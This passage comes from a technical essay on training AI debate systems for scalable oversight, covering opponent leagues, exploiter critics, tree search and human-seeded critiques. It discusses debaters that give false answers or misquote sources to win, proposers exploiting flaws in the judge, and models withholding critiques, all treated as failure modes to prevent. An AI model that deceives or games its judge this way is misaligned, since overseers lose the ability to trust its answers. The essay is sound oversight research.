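The weights depend on the proposer's current behaviour. Once the proposer switches to true answers, it does equally well against all ten critics, so the new critic's share falls back to 10% and the misquotation again scores slightly higher than the truth. If the proposer drifts back to lying, the new critic's weight rises again. A fixed minimum share for critics that once beat the proposer would keep the incentive to answer truthfully steady.

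### Average and worst-case replay

Concentrating on the hardest opponents approximates training for the worst case instead of the average. An informal 2026 experiment compared the two approaches using small neural networks that played tic-tac-toe. Networks that trained only against each other's current version were unstable and did worst. Training on the average score against four randomly chosen past opponents gave mostly smooth learning curves, with some sudden jumps and collapses. Training against whichever of the four was strongest gave the best and most stable results. Tic-tac-toe is a tiny game whose rules determine the winner exactly, so these results are only a hint about debate.

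When four critics are drawn at random from the pool of ten, the new one is among them 40% of the time. With average replay, the misquotation still scores 0.82. With worst-case replay, the new critic becomes the opponent whenever it is drawn, so the misquotation scores 0.58 and telling the truth scores higher.

But worst-case replay depends more heavily on the judge. Suppose one stored critic can exploit the judge to win 95% of the votes against any answer. A proposer that always faces its strongest opponent gets a reward of 0.05 whether its answer is true or false, so the reward carries no information about honesty. This problem doesn't arise in StarCraft, because the rules of the game determine the winner.

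### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing population of three kinds of agent. All began as copies of models trained to imitate human games. Periodically, a frozen copy of an agent joined the league as a permanent opponent.

| Agent | Trains against | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Latest main agents (35%), all past players with weighting (50%), and past players that now beat it (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
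| Main exploiter | Main agents, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players, with weighting | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. It can win with a trick that any other opponent would easily stop, and the main agents then have to learn to stop it too. League exploiters search for strategies that beat every player so far.

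The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three playable races, making 12 agents. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips, about 17,000 chip-days in all, and the league grew to almost 900 players. In anonymous online games, the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, up from 84% before reinforcement learning.

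The results also suggest that the agents did not keep cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium over all the players so far. The equilibrium gave older players little weight, so the newer ones had mostly overtaken them without losing to old strategies. Main exploiters also became less successful over time.

They tested the parts of the league in smaller runs with a single race and map, and compared the results by Elo rating. Main agents alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters.

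Adding past opponents alone helped much less. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, 21 points below an even mix of self-play and weighted past opponents, while uniform fictitious play reached 1,143. Pure self-play led to more forgetting than the other methods, but agents could reach a strong rating without playing a large share of their games against old opponents. For debate, this suggests that a trainer with a limited budget should prioritize exploiters over replay.

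*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters find weaknesses much better when trainers give each one a specific goal. In debate, trainers could assign each exploiter a different kind of flaw to look for, such as misquotations or missing cases, much as an archive has separate cells for different kinds of flaw.

### What an exploiter critic adds to the search

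An exploiter critic would earn reward only for beating the current proposer, so it would not have to handle others. Trainers would discard or reset its weights once it had succeeded. This helps the search for refutations.

The reset undoes the narrowing that earlier training caused. In the earlier example of a stock complaint that crowds out a refutation, a critic reset to the reference policy would regain its original 55% chance of sampling that refutation in 800 attempts. The critic is also unlikely to relearn the stock complaint if the proposer has learned to answer it.

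An exploiter trains against one opponent, so it doesn't need to do well against opponents in general. A general critic that checks quotations in every answer wastes much of its word limit when most errors lie elsewhere, but an exploiter whose opponent has settled on misquoting can check them every time.

Training against earlier opponents can also help when the current proposer is too hard to beat. An exploiter that never wins gets no learning signal, even after a reset. In that case, AlphaStar's main exploiters play some of their games against past main agents, weighted by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's probability of winning. This favors opponents near the exploiter's own level. An opponent that it beats half the time gets about five times the weight of one it beats 5% of the time. In debate, an earlier proposer that misquotes clumsily could teach a critic to check quotations,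 and the critic could then improve against subtler misquotations.

Trainers can also use an exploiter as the proposer. It would look for false answers that the current critic fails to refute, and the main critic would then train on them. The exploiter would not supply the refutations, but it would give the critic practice where it is weak.

Training an exploiter doubles as the frozen-proposer test that Buhl and colleagues suggest. Before adding the exploiter to the pool, trainers would still have to read its winning critiques to check that they don't win by exploiting the judge.

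### Opponents in debate training so far

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an early attempt to train debaters, in which a version of Claude 2 argued both sides of reading-comprehension questions. During training, the current model always played both debaters. Saved versions debated each other only afterwards, in tournaments where later versions beat earlier ones. Neither debater saw the other's argument, so neither could refute it directly. A more varied pool of opponents would therefore only have changed the evidence that the judge compared.

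The update also reports that differences in the debaters' Elo ratings seriously affected the judge's accuracy. This matters when training mixes strong and weak opponents, because a strong proposer can beat an old, weak critic with a false answer, and the reward then reinforces the lie. StarCraft agents also gain little from weak opponents, but beating one does not teach them anything false. Debate trainers therefore have a further reason to weight the pool towards opponents strong enough to compete.

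In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reused data from earlier training. In each of two rounds, the current model debated itself and produced 7,512 pairs of speeches for training. They combined the second batch with the first and trained again from the starting model, so half of the final data came from debates between earlier models. This differs from fictitious play because the new model's speeches faced only its own copies, and the older pairs show only how old speeches fared against old opponents. In a tournament between checkpoints after training, the final model won 82.5% of debates against the starting model.

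Kenton and colleagues also trained one model by self-play as both proposer and critic. They tested for cycling with cross-play, in which each checkpoint debated opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% of the training run earlier and later. The critic improved for about the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the results showed no clear cycling.

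This plateau in cross-play is good evidence against a persistent slow cycle, in which each new critic would keep beating a slightly earlier proposer and the apparent progress would never stop. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because these comparisons did not pair a late critic with a much earlier proposer. A very fast cycle, with several turns between checkpoints, might also have looked like noise. Cross-play would also plateau whether the debaters had reached a true equilibrium or had both failed to explore the same refutations. An exploiter could help distinguish these two cases.

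Kenton and colleagues also found, in preliminary experiments, that training against frozen critics accessed through an API worked no better than training with no critic. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. This is evidence against using a pool that never gains new members, but weaker evidence against a league, where most frozen members are snapshots of trained critics and the main agents still spend part of their time on self-play.

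### Cheap members

Full copies of a large model take a lot of storage and compute, so populations of language models may need members that use less. Prompts, which DebateQD evolved, use the least. A prompt takes almost no storage, but it can only elicit behaviour that the model can already produce on request.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write policies as readable programs within the response-oracle framework, instead of training a neural network for each response. Requiring members of a population to beat every past opponent can make them more alike, as in Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments. Exploiters do not have to meet this requirement, so they can help preserve differences.

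Adapters are a middle option between prompts and full copies of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays fixed, so many adapters can share one base model in memory. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters this way to save memory, though not to build a population. An adapter for their 8-billion-parameter model has about 340 million parameters, or 4% of the base. At two bytes per parameter, 20 complete critics would take 320 gigabytes, while one base model with 20 adapters would take about 30.

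The saving makes it practical to keep a league of debaters in memory. No one has tested in debate whether adapters can learn strategies as different as those of AlphaStar's exploiters. Adapters change less of the model, which may make it harder for an exploiter to move far from the starting policy.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to training against a population is that opponents descended from one base model may all miss the same refutations. They can differ in strategy while knowing the same facts and making the same reasoning mistakes.

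How much an exploiter helps depends on why the refutation is rare. The hit rate is the chance that the critic looks in the right place, multiplied by the chance that it recognises the error there. Suppose a critic examines a quotation in one critique out of 1,000 and recognises a misquotation half the time it looks, for a hit rate of 0.05%. An exploiter that learns to examine every quotation has a hit rate of 50%, a thousand times higher, even if it is no better at recognising misquotations.

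Now suppose the critic always looks in the right place but recognises the error only once in a million attempts, because that requires a fact the base model barely learned. Every exploiter starts with the same hit rate. Between them, ten exploiters with 100,000 attempts each have a 63% chance of finding the refutation, the same as one critic with a million attempts, so the population helps only by adding samples.

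The evidence on strategy is mixed. AlphaStar's exploiters all came from the same starting models, yet they quickly explored armies that the main agents rarely built. Another team trained a similar league on a single StarCraft match-up, with one main agent and four exploiters. Its agents kept improving, but after five days their strategies still had very little variety. Exploiters that start from a model with a narrow range of strategies may not move far beyond it. On knowledge, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained with the true labels could learn to tell right from wrong maths answers, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the main limit on their problems.

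Adding critics built on a different base model is the most direct remedy, because a model trained on different data may have learned facts that the first did not. The benefit depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. Suppose each misses 30% of false answers. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. If the second misses 80% of the false answers that the first misses, both miss 24%, a modest gain. Substantial overlap is likely because models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text.

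Trainers can use problems with known answers to measure how much two critics' blind spots overlap. They collect the false answers that one critic fails to refute and count how many the other refutes. If the second critic refutes these far less often than it usually refutes false answers, the two share blind spots. The same test on two exploiters from one base model would show whether the pool adds more than extra samples would.

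A critic from another base model can be useful even if it is weaker overall, since an exploiter needs to beat only one opponent. It may also reduce the danger that a model withholds critiques that would hurt it as a proposer, because the second model does not play both roles. But the failure of frozen critics suggests that the second model still needs training, and running two base models loses much of the saving from adapters. The main critic could imitate the refutations the second model finds, so that the proposer still faces them after the second model is removed.

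### Costs

The main drawback of training against a population is the extra training it requires. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents were exploiters, so three-quarters of the training hardware went to agents that did not play in the final evaluation. Lanctot and colleagues note that each new response may have to relearn basic skills if it starts from scratch. They shortened the process by training a fixed number of generations in parallel, which meant that agents trained against slightly outdated opponents. Language-model exploiters avoid most of the relearning because they start from a model that can already write a critique.

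Memory during training is a tighter limit than storage. Kenton and colleagues note that just giving the proposer and critic separate weights would double the memory they need. A full checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, so storing 900 of them would take about 14 terabytes, compared with 0.6 terabytes for 900 adapters.

Ranking the members takes many debates. A pool of 20 proposers and 20 critics has 400 pairs, and measuring each pair's win rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 385 debates. The total is 154,000 debates, or 1.2 million judge votes at eight votes each. Adding one more member to each side requires 41 new pairs and about 16,000 debates. The weights can instead come from the results of games played during training, as in Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version. This avoids a separate tournament but gives noisier estimates.

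Results between frozen members stay valid as long as the judge doesn't change, whereas the scores in an archive change whenever the proposer does. The 2023 Anthropic experiments also trained the judge, and in a league with a changing judge, trainers would have to replay old matches to learn which critics still win.

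## Searching a tree of possible arguments

Tree search works with a single model, whereas a population finds more critiques by adding critics. Tree search samples several arguments at each turn of a debate, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and uses the verdicts to decide which argument was best. Programs that play chess and Go choose their moves in much the same way.

### Passing verdicts back up the tree

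The tree starts at the question and branches into the answers the proposer might give. Each answer branches into the critiques it might face, and each critique branches into possible rebuttals. A path from the question to an endpoint, called a leaf, is one complete debate. The judge scores each leaf by the share of votes that go to the proposer.

Minimax passes these scores back towards the question. The proposer chooses the rebuttal, so a critique gets the highest score among its rebuttals. The critic chooses the critique, so an answer gets the lowest score among its critiques. The proposer then gives the answer with the highest score.

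In the earlier travel claim, the policy pays an allowance for each full day. The correct total is £480, but a proposer who leaves out the word "full" gets £560. Suppose the tree holds three critiques of each answer.

| Answer | Critique | Proposer's score after the best rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| £560 (false) | The answer gives no source for the £40 rate | 0.8 |
| £560 (false) | The hotel may have charged less | 0.9 |
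| £560 (false) | Step 1 misquotes the policy | 0.1 |
| £480 (true) | The answer gives no source for the £40 rate | 0.7 |
| £480 (true) | The hotel may have charged less | 0.8 |
| £480 (true) | The trip lasted five days | 0.75 |

The first 0.8 might be the better of two rebuttal scores, 0.8 for quoting the rate from the policy and 0.5 for calling the rate well known. Under minimax, the false answer is worth 0.1 and the true one 0.7, so the proposer answers £480. Without the critique about the misquotation, the false answer would be worth 0.8 and the proposer would choose it.

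That critique has this effect only if it is in the tree. If the critic writes it once in 100 attempts, a tree with three sampled critiques per answer contains it only 3% of the time.

### Nested best-of-N

Minimax assumes that each player always picks the best option in the tree. Gould, Martin and colleagues of Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, use a softer version in which researchers can set how well each player chooses. It relies on best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. The calculation starts at the leaves:

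1. Sample N answers to a question, M critiques of each answer and, in longer debates, R rebuttals to each critique.
2. Have the judge say whether each answer is correct after reading the debate. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no".
3. Calculate how often a best-of-m critic would choose each critique, and average the answer's scores with those weights. Rebuttals go through the same step first.
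4. Calculate how often a best-of-n proposer would choose each answer, given those averages. The total probability of the correct answers is the proposer's accuracy.

The weights come from a formula. If an item has rank r in a pool of N, with rank N for the highest score, best-of-n chooses it with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above the item. The second is the chance that all of them rank below it. The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because a lower proposer's score is better for the critic. In a pool of 50, the best item has a weight of 2% at n = 1, 18% at n = 10 and 64% at n = 50.

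In the travel example, a best-of-3 critic chooses the misquotation 70% of the time. The false answer is then worth 0.31 and the true one 0.72. Because the formula gives the weights, researchers can vary n and m separately without generating new text.

### Evidence from a full debate tree

Gould and colleagues used the method as a stand-in for debate training so they could test debate formats before paying for a training run. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged. They repeated the tests with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges.

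The 28 questions came from three domains: competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), computer-checked proofs (miniF2F-Lean) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). To leave room for improvement, only questions that Sonnet got right in one to four of eight attempts were included. Each question had 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took 52,550 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 a question. Judging added about $3.

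Optimising the proposer against the judge without a critic raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the proposer was exploiting flaws in the judge. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, and it reversed much of the accuracy loss on the programming and proof questions. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

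Extra text could explain some of these gains, so Gould and colleagues also gave a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs. The general pattern also held on 30 randomly selected questions.

Optimising the critic had no detectable effect on the proposer's accuracy. A critic that simply followed its prompt did about as well as a best-of-10 critic, and the same was true of rebuttals. Gould and colleagues say this does not settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The estimates become noisier as optimisation increases, because they depend more heavily on a few critiques. The questions may also have been too easy, or the proposer too weakly optimised, for a better critic to matter.

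The comparison also understates what search contributed, because the "unoptimised" score was already an average over 50 critiques. At m = 1 the formula gives every critique the same weight. A follow-up analysis posted under the article found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, but using the same samples to pick the strongest critique helped very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

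Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, and on those the stronger critiques worked out a numerical counterexample. One of these questions asks for the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested a star with two arms of length one, calculated 6 moves and concluded that the formula was right for that case, which left the proposer with a score of 0.59. In the strongest critique, the critic calculated 4 moves for the same star, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

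The correct figure is 5. The first move reaches one tip, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip takes three more moves on average. The formula gives 6, so the winning critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the correct value. The search selected it because it convinced the judge despite its faulty arithmetic.

The debaters also had no private space to reason. A critic would raise several supposed flaws and withdraw them in front of the judge before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each debater instead reasons in a section hidden from the judge and the opponent.

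Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics worked no better than no critic, which seems to conflict with the finding that a prompted critic is enough. The two results could both be true, because best-of-20 changes a proposer much less than a long training run, which gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

In an earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate formats on nine tasks with 128 questions each and found that best-of-N sampling had little effect on the judge's accuracy. A model chose among the sampled arguments by picking the one that seemed most persuasive, without following each one to a verdict.

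### Monte Carlo tree search

Searching a full tree devotes as much effort to hopeless branches as to promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree gradually and devotes more effort to the branches that look worth exploring. It starts at the question and follows existing branches until it can add a new argument. It then estimates the value of that argument, either by playing the debate out or by using a model's prediction. Finally, it updates the average reward of every branch on the path and repeats.

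The selection rule decides which branch to follow. In the common version, the search takes the branch a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average reward so far for the player whose turn it is, N is the number of visits to the current point, n(a) is the number of times the search has taken branch a, and c sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. The table applies the rule to 20 visits, with c = 0.5.

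| Critique of the £560 answer | Tries | Critic's average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source for the £40 rate | 14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| The hotel may have charged less | 5 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| The employee left in the evening | 1 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The search goes back to the complaint about the evening departure, even though that complaint has done no better than the one about the hotel. If the critic gets another turn, that branch may lead to an explanation of why the hour matters, and so to the misquotation.

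This rule needs a list of possible moves. Chess has one but debate doesn't, so a debate search has to sample critiques from the model. A common approach is to add branches slowly as visits accumulate, for example in proportion to the square root of the number of visits. A point with 10,000 visits would then have about 100 critiques.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also uses the probability P(a) that its policy gives to each move. Its bonus is c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)), which directs the search towards moves the policy is more likely to choose. Suppose c = 1, the policy produces a stock complaint 60% of the time and a refutation 0.1% of the time, the stock complaint earns 0.2, and an untried critique counts as earning 0. The search would first try the refutation after about 41,000 visits, whereas plain sampling would take about 1,000 attempts on average to produce it.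 AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search partly for this reason, and a debate search would need something similar.

### Why the moves are whole arguments

In a board game, the rules define the moves, and each move is small. A language model produces tokens, so a tree could in principle branch at every token. With only three options per token, a 200-token critique would have about 10^95 versions, most of them differing only in wording, and the judge cannot score half a sentence. Minimax also depends on whose turn it is, and the turn passes only when a debater finishes an argument.

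*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) studies a related choice in mathematics and coding, which is where to restart a model's solution partway through. The method restarts only at line breaks, because branches that start in the middle of a word differ for trivial reasons. It asks the model for its current answer at each line break and restarts just before the step that changed this answer most. Restarting where the model was least certain of its next tokens worked less well, because that uncertainty is often about wording. On one solution to a competition problem, ten restarts chosen by the change in answer covered 3.6 times as much of the change in the chance of success as ten chosen by token uncertainty.

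A debate search could instead get a provisional verdict from the judge after each paragraph of a long critique and branch where the verdict changed most. This would waste fewer branches on rewording, but it would miss lines of attack whose early steps don't change the verdict.

Another option is to search over short plans, such as "check the quotation in step 1", and write out in full only the plans that look promising. Generating a 15-token plan takes much less compute than generating a 200-token critique, but the search still needs a way to tell which plans are good before the critic has written the argument.

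### Turning search into training

Search finds a better argument for one debate, but changing how the debater argues requires training it on the result. AlphaZero plays games using search, trains its network to choose moves in the proportions in which the search tried them, and then searches again with the improved network. For debate, trainers would similarly fine-tune the critic on the critiques that search selected, and then repeat the process.

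Suppose the critic produces a certain kind of refutation 1% of the time and the search keeps the best of ten critiques. Refutations of that kind then make up 9.6% of the selected critiques. If the critic learns to match that proportion, their share rises to 63% in the next round and almost 100% in the one after. If the critic instead produced them one time in a million, each round would still multiply their share by about ten on average. But a round with 1,000 answers and ten critiques of each would have only a 1% chance of containing even one to imitate.

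Branching rollouts use the tree to calculate rewards for a policy gradient. Kenton and colleagues, for example, sample several responses at one random turn, a method they call "prefix-then-diverge" because the responses share a prefix, the debate up to that turn. They play each response out to a verdict, sampling one response at each later turn, and update the policy using only the responses at the chosen turn.

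The fixed prefix makes the comparison fair. If each critique came from a separate debate, a critic could earn a higher reward just because its opponent had given a worse answer. The scheme also needs much less text than a full tree. With eight responses at the chosen turn, a debate of answer, critique and rebuttal needs 10 to 24 pieces of text, depending on which turn trainers choose. A full tree with eight options at every turn needs 584.

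But the tree is wide at only one turn. When training updates the proposer's answers, each answer faces a single sampled critique, so a false answer usually goes unrefuted if its refutation is rare. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) samples several continuations of each piece of reasoning to estimate its value better. Debate training could similarly sample several critiques of each answer and reward the proposer with the average score, which reduces noise, or the lowest score, which is closer to minimax but more sensitive to a single critique that exploits the judge.

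### Tree-structured rollouts in language-model training

Most evidence about training with trees comes from mathematics, coding and search tasks, which have no opponent. The usual baseline is GRPO, which samples a group of complete solutions to a problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit. Tree methods restart some solutions partway through, so trainers can compare the outcomes of different versions of a step.

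Restarting also saves tokens. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a continuation from a random point uses about half as many tokens as a full rollout. Four full solutions with two restarts each therefore give 12 complete solutions for about as many tokens as eight full rollouts. *R²-Searcher* (2026) likewise estimates that trees give about 1.5 times as many complete rollouts for the same budget.

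In *TreeRPO* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained for 360 steps scored 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher on four benchmarks than one trained with GRPO, and its answers used 18% fewer tokens on average. *TreeRL* (2025) replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a method that is easier to run in parallel and adds branches where the model's next-token prediction is least certain. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) generates one main path per question and evaluates each branch against its siblings.

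*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* compared ways of placing branches, with the rest of the training unchanged. On the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, average maths accuracy was 23.3% with branches placed where the model's answer shifted, 20.7% with branches at uncertain text and 19.5% with branches at the midpoint. On Qwen3-4B, the best placement led by less than one point, and on one coding comparison the midpoint did best. The paper reports each run at its best checkpoint, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods.

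These results are more relevant to assigning credit than to finding rare outputs. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) notes that earlier methods used trees mainly to assign credit or improve efficiency, and aims to use them to widen the range of solutions a model can reach.

Whether branching helps a critic find a refutation depends on which part of the critique is hard. Suppose the critic decides where to look in the first half of a critique and has to recognise the error in the second half. The budget allows either eight full critiques or four critiques with two restarts each from the middle.

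| Chance of looking in the right place | Chance of then recognising the error | Eight separate critiques | Tree of the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Tree search works worse than sampling separate critiques when the critic rarely looks in the right place, because all the branches of a critique share its first half. It works better when the hard part comes later in the critique.

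Trees can also help once a critic has won. In the debate over how many primes lie below a bound, a critic that has reached the false entry could go back to each of its 20 choices and try the other half. Those branches would all lose, so the critic would learn that all 20 choices mattered. Until the first win, every branch earns zero, so comparing branches doesn't show which choices are better.

### Tree planners built for debate

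*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeDebater, a system for competitive debates on motions with no correct answer. Before the debate, the system writes a tree of claims, counterarguments and replies for each side. During the debate, it uses a second tree to track which points still stand, and chooses what to attack or defend within a time limit.

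Scoring models rate how strongly each argument attacks or supports another, so the planner doesn't need a verdict on every path. The strength of an argument x, looking k moves ahead, is

f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ max f_{k−1}(x′)

where f_0 is the argument's own score, x′ ranges over the counterarguments to it, and γ reduces the weight of later moves. Suppose a claim scores 0.8, its two counterarguments score 0.3 and 0.6, and γ is 0.5. Looking one move ahead, the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the stronger counterargument has a reply that scores 0.7, its own strength falls to 0.25. The weaker counterargument is now the greater threat, and the claim is worth 0.65.

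When TreeDebater and an earlier multi-agent system continued the same debate using Gemini 2.0 Flash, people preferred TreeDebater's next speech in 45% of comparisons and the other system's in 28%. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 50% and 20%. In full debates on four motions with Gemini, 46% of the audience moved towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards the other system's. On seven motions with DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%. Only three people voted on each debate, so the gap with DeepSeek is weak evidence.

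More than half of the points that TreeDebater could make had already appeared in its prepared trees, which supports the idea that a model can anticipate many of an opponent's arguments by searching ahead. But the experiment does not show that planning finds refutations, because Wang and colleagues measured persuasion on motions where neither side is false and did not train the model's weights.

### Search draws from the current policy

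The current critic generates every critique in the tree. If each critique of a false answer has a 0.001 chance of refuting it, 50 critiques contain a refutation 4.9% of the time, and in the remaining cases even a perfect selection rule has no refutation to choose.

A tree search can find a refutation of a false claim and still reward an answer that makes it. Suppose all 50 answers in a tree make the same mistake, and each faces 50 critiques. The 2,500 critiques have a 92% chance of including at least one refutation, but on average 47 or 48 of the answers go unrefuted, and a proposer that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick one of those. Researchers could fix this by trying each winning critique against every answer that contains the same claim. This would take few extra resources when judging takes as few as it did in Gould and colleagues' experiment.

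The pool can also become less varied as training proceeds. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that two continuations from the same point reached the same final answer about 5% of the time with the base Qwen model and 63% of the time after reinforcement learning. After that training, even well-placed branches led to nearly identical continuations. A critic that has narrowed in this way would fill a tree with versions of its usual objection.

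But search can find new combinations. Suppose a critic makes a weak complaint one time in ten, and then finds the refutation one time in 20. It succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts. A tree search that keeps the complaint and samples 20 follow-ups has a 64% chance of finding the refutation. This works only if the debate or the search procedure lets the critic build on its earlier attempt, and if something marks the weak complaint as worth pursuing. OpenAI's beam search for critiques, which extends several partial critiques and keeps the best, also depends on a score that ranks promising partial critiques highly.

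### How the cost grows with depth

The number of texts in a full tree multiplies with each turn. If the critic had another turn in Gould and colleagues' setup, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, the tree would need a million more calls and the cost per question would rise from about $500 to about $10,000. Even the original tree is too expensive for ordinary training, since one training step on 1,000 questions would cost about half a million dollars.

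Pruning avoids some of this computation. In the travel example, once the search has established that the true answer has a value of at least 0.7, it can skip the remaining critiques of the false answer after finding one that lowers its value to 0.1. The search can't stop early on an answer that survives, because the next critique might defeat it. Most of the compute therefore goes to answers that appear correct, including false ones whose refutation is missing.

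Sampling in stages saves more calls. A search could generate five critiques of each of 50 answers, keep the ten best answers and generate 45 more critiques of each. That takes 750 calls for answers and critiques, compared with 2,550 for the full pool. However, a few misleading critiques in the first stage could eliminate a true answer.

Monte Carlo tree search allocates its calls more flexibly, but Gould and colleagues point out that it explores a different tree for each choice of proposer and critic strength, so researchers can't reuse one pool to compare many settings. Their judge had to give its verdict in a single token, because sampling a reasoning judge many times at every leaf would multiply the computation again.

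## Starting from human-written critiques and planted errors

Tree search can't select a refutation that the critic never writes, but people can supply one. Trainers can mix human-written critiques with the critic's own attempts, turn them into hints, or have the critic imitate them or continue from partway through one. A related method is to put a known flaw into a correct answer, which guarantees that a refutation exists.

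AlphaStar's agents also started from models trained to imitate human games. During reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues kept penalising the agents for moving away from this imitation policy, so that the search could still find human strategies. The language-model experiments in this area mostly involve mathematics, code or summaries, and none involved training debaters to argue against each other.

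### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Supervised training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those in its training examples. Suppose the critic refutes the misquotation in the travel claim once in a million attempts, because it almost never compares a quotation with its source. Trainers then fine-tune it on human critiques, 2% of which make that comparison. If the critic now makes the comparison in 2% of its own critiques, and recognises the misquotation in half of those, it succeeds in 1% of attempts.

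| | Before imitation | After imitation | After a stock complaint takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| Chance in 8 samples | 0.0008% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Chance in 800 samples | 0.08% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Samples for an even chance | about 693,000 | 69 | 555 |

Imitation also reduces the KL penalty for giving the refutation, if trainers use the fine-tuned critic as the new reference policy. At β = 0.5, the optimal critic gives the refutation 0.0007% of the time with the old reference policy and about 7% of the time with the new one.

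The last column of the table shows how later training can undo the gain. While the proposer isn't misquoting anything, the critic gets no reward for checking quotations. If a stock complaint grows from 20% to 90% of the critic's output during that time, the refutation's probability falls to an eighth of its earlier value, so much of the benefit is gone by the time the proposer starts to misquote.

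Imitation can also narrow the policy. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, trained models on 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem raised the single-attempt success rate but quickly collapsed entropy, and pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They expect a much larger set of solutions to avoid this.

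### Human critiques inside the training batch

A second approach puts the demonstration directly into reinforcement learning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for maths in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, using a method called LUFFY. Each group of eight solutions contained seven from the model in training and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

In debate, the eighth output would be a human critique, added to seven sampled from the critic. If the critic's seven attempts fail and the human refutation wins, the critic learns from a refutation it never sampled. Once all seven attempts win, the human critique no longer beats the baseline and has no effect.

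The policy gradient assumes that the current policy produced the samples, so demonstrations need a correction. The standard one multiplies each token's update by

w = π(token) / π_demo(token)

where π is the trained model's probability for the token and π_demo is the demonstrator's. Nobody knows the probabilities behind a human's choice of words. Yan and colleagues simply set π_demo to 1, even for DeepSeek-R1, which leaves the model's own probability as the weight.

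That choice makes the largest possible push on a token proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at a probability of 0.001. The model therefore learns mostly from the parts of a demonstration that it already finds likely, and barely learns the unusual step that made the demonstration worth including. With this weighting alone, accuracy rose quickly at first, then soon levelled off and ended about where ordinary reinforcement learning did. LUFFY replaces w with w/(w + 0.1), which reduces the 250-fold gap between the two tokens to about sevenfold.

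The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks and three tests in other subjects.

| Training method | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Imitation alone | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

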